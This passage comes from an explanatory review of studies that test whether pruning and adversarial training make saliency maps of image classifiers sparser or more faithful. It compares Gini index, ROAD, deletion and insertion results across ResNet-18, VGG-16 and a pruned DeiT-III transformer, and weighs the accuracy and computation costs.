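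These ratings show what the students liked to see. The students didn't know which pixels the networks used, so they couldn't judge whether a map was faithful. They also trusted the smoothed network more, although it makes about twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one on unaltered images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets their images came from.

### Pruning convolutional networks

Pruning deletes some of a network's weights, usually the smallest, and often retrains the rest. People use it to make networks smaller and faster. It might also make maps sparser, if a network with fewer connections relies on fewer pixels.

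*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette. The researchers removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their values before training, trained the network again, and repeated the cycle until 70 per cent of the weights were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 86 per cent throughout. The best amount of pruning depended on the map method and on the score:

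| | Raw gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsest maps (Gini index) | about 10% pruned | about 20% pruned |
| Best ROAD score | 20% pruned | 50 to 70% pruned |
| Maps look sharper | 10 to 30% pruned | 10 to 30% pruned |
| Background noise returns | from 50% pruned | from 50% pruned |

The researchers write in one place that the maps' gains in sparsity level off under heavy pruning and in another that the maps become less sparse. In either case, light pruning was enough to get the sparsest maps.

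With Integrated Gradients, the maps that looked noisiest had the best ROAD scores. One possible reason is that the heavily pruned networks really did use more of the background. For the class "parachute", the researchers also grouped image patches by the internal features they activated. In the unpruned network, the most important groups showed bright canopies against the sky. From 30 per cent pruning onwards, the most important groups increasingly included unrelated textures and water, which the researchers describe as a greater reliance on background. If they are right, a background pixel that appears only in the pruned network's map may be correct. This evidence is tentative, since the researchers judged the groups by eye and examined only one class.

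Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, pruned 10 to 20 per cent of the weights or filters of traffic-sign classifiers, before or after training. They claim that pruning makes maps sparser and more faithful, but their results don't support the claim about sparsity. On American signs with VGG-16, pruning after training changed the Gini index by at most 0.01 in either direction, and pruning before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.25. On German signs, no pruned network had a higher index than the unpruned one.

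Suwal and colleagues acknowledge little numerical gain, but argue that the maps look clearer and follow the outlines of objects. A map can look better without being sparser, but a clearer outline doesn't show that the network uses it. Adversarial training also didn't reliably increase sparsity. It lowered the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 on the American signs and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on the German ones, so the gains on ordinary photographs don't carry over to every kind of image.

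When the highest-ranked pixels were removed to test faithfulness, most of the pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the ordinary one on the American signs, but the curves for the raw gradient overlapped on the German signs. Removing whole filters before training lowered the Gini index of SmoothGrad by 0.21, yet this network's accuracy curves were among the steepest. Its maps may have been more faithful because they were less sparse, or the network, whose accuracy was 91.3 per cent instead of 97.6, may have been more easily disrupted by any removal of pixels.

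### Pruned vision transformers and random maps

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) used two controls that the earlier pruning studies lacked. One was a network that went through the same retraining without pruning. The other was a random order of pixels for each image, which shows how much losing pixels degrades a network's output regardless of the map.

The network was DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and the maps came from a method designed for transformers. The table gives the areas for 2,000 images. The pruned networks are those that Zhang retrained on the correct labels.

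| Network | Deletion, map | Deletion, random | Insertion, map | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.599 | 0.394 |
| Retrained, not pruned | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.708 | 0.384 |
| 50% pruned | 0.205 | 0.389 | 0.706 | 0.388 |
| 70% pruned | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.662 | 0.316 |
| 90% pruned | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.354 | 0.093 |

The deletion score of the map improves steadily with pruning, from 0.216 to 0.084, but the area for random deletion falls faster, from 0.394 to 0.093. The improvement is therefore not strong evidence that pruning makes maps more faithful. At 90 per cent pruning, the map is only 0.01 better than chance, compared with 0.18 for the original network. Zhang concludes that the pruned networks are fragile rather than better explained. When Zhang replaced a random tenth of the internal units with their average values, the original network kept 76 per cent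 of its accuracy, the network pruned by 70 per cent kept about half, and the one pruned by 90 per cent kept almost none.

The advantage over chance is also flawed as a measure, because it can't be larger than the random area. At 70 per cent pruning it falls to 0.14, but the map's area is still 43 per cent below the random one, almost the same as the 45 per cent for the original network. The network pruned by 90 per cent is the only one with a clearly smaller gap, at 10 per cent. Yet in the insertion test, even that network's map has an area nearly four times the random one. A fragile network may fail as soon as any pixels are missing but recover sooner when they return in connected regions rather than as scattered dots. So neither test alone shows how good the heavily pruned network's maps are.

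The unpruned control is just as important because retraining alone raised the insertion score from 0.599 to 0.708, partly by making the network more confident. Comparing only the original network with the one pruned by 50 per cent would have made this entire gain seem to come from pruning. Removing up to half of the weights made practically no difference to either score compared with the control.

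This makes the ROAD gains of the heavily pruned ResNet-18 doubtful, because the transformer was already fragile at 70 per cent. The results at 10 to 20 per cent are less doubtful, because the transformer withstood random deletion as well as the control did at those levels. But those gains could still come from the retraining, and a convolutional network may behave differently from a transformer.

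Zhang tested whether a pruned network makes simpler decisions, but didn't measure how sparse the maps were. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a small set of internal units that reproduces the network's decisions about that class. These sets contained 15.0 per cent of the units in the original network and 15.8 per cent in the two networks retrained on labels, so having fewer weights didn't reduce the number of units involved in a decision. Zhang suggests that training a network with few weights from the start might work better, but hasn't tested this for vision transformers.

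### What a new model costs

The most obvious drawback of changing the model is lost accuracy. The adversarially trained networks of Bhusal and colleagues lost 10 to 26 points, although the results of Chalasani and colleagues suggest that a weaker adversary can give much of the sparsity with a smaller loss. Pruning reduces accuracy less at first. The ResNet-18 lost none at 20 or 30 per cent pruning, but the transformer's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 61.5 per cent at 90 per cent pruning.

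Adversarial training also takes far more computation. On the two collections of small images, Bhusal and colleagues used 40 steps to search for the worst change, and each step runs the network forwards and backwards, so one training step takes roughly 40 times as much work as usual. But the network also becomes harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 4.8 to 54.3 per cent, which may justify the extra computation even for someone who doesn't care about maps.

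As with the smoothed ReLU networks, retraining doesn't help explain a decision that a network has already made. If a hospital has to explain why its classifier missed a tumour, it needs a map of that classifier, because a retrained network could give the same wrong answer based on different pixels.
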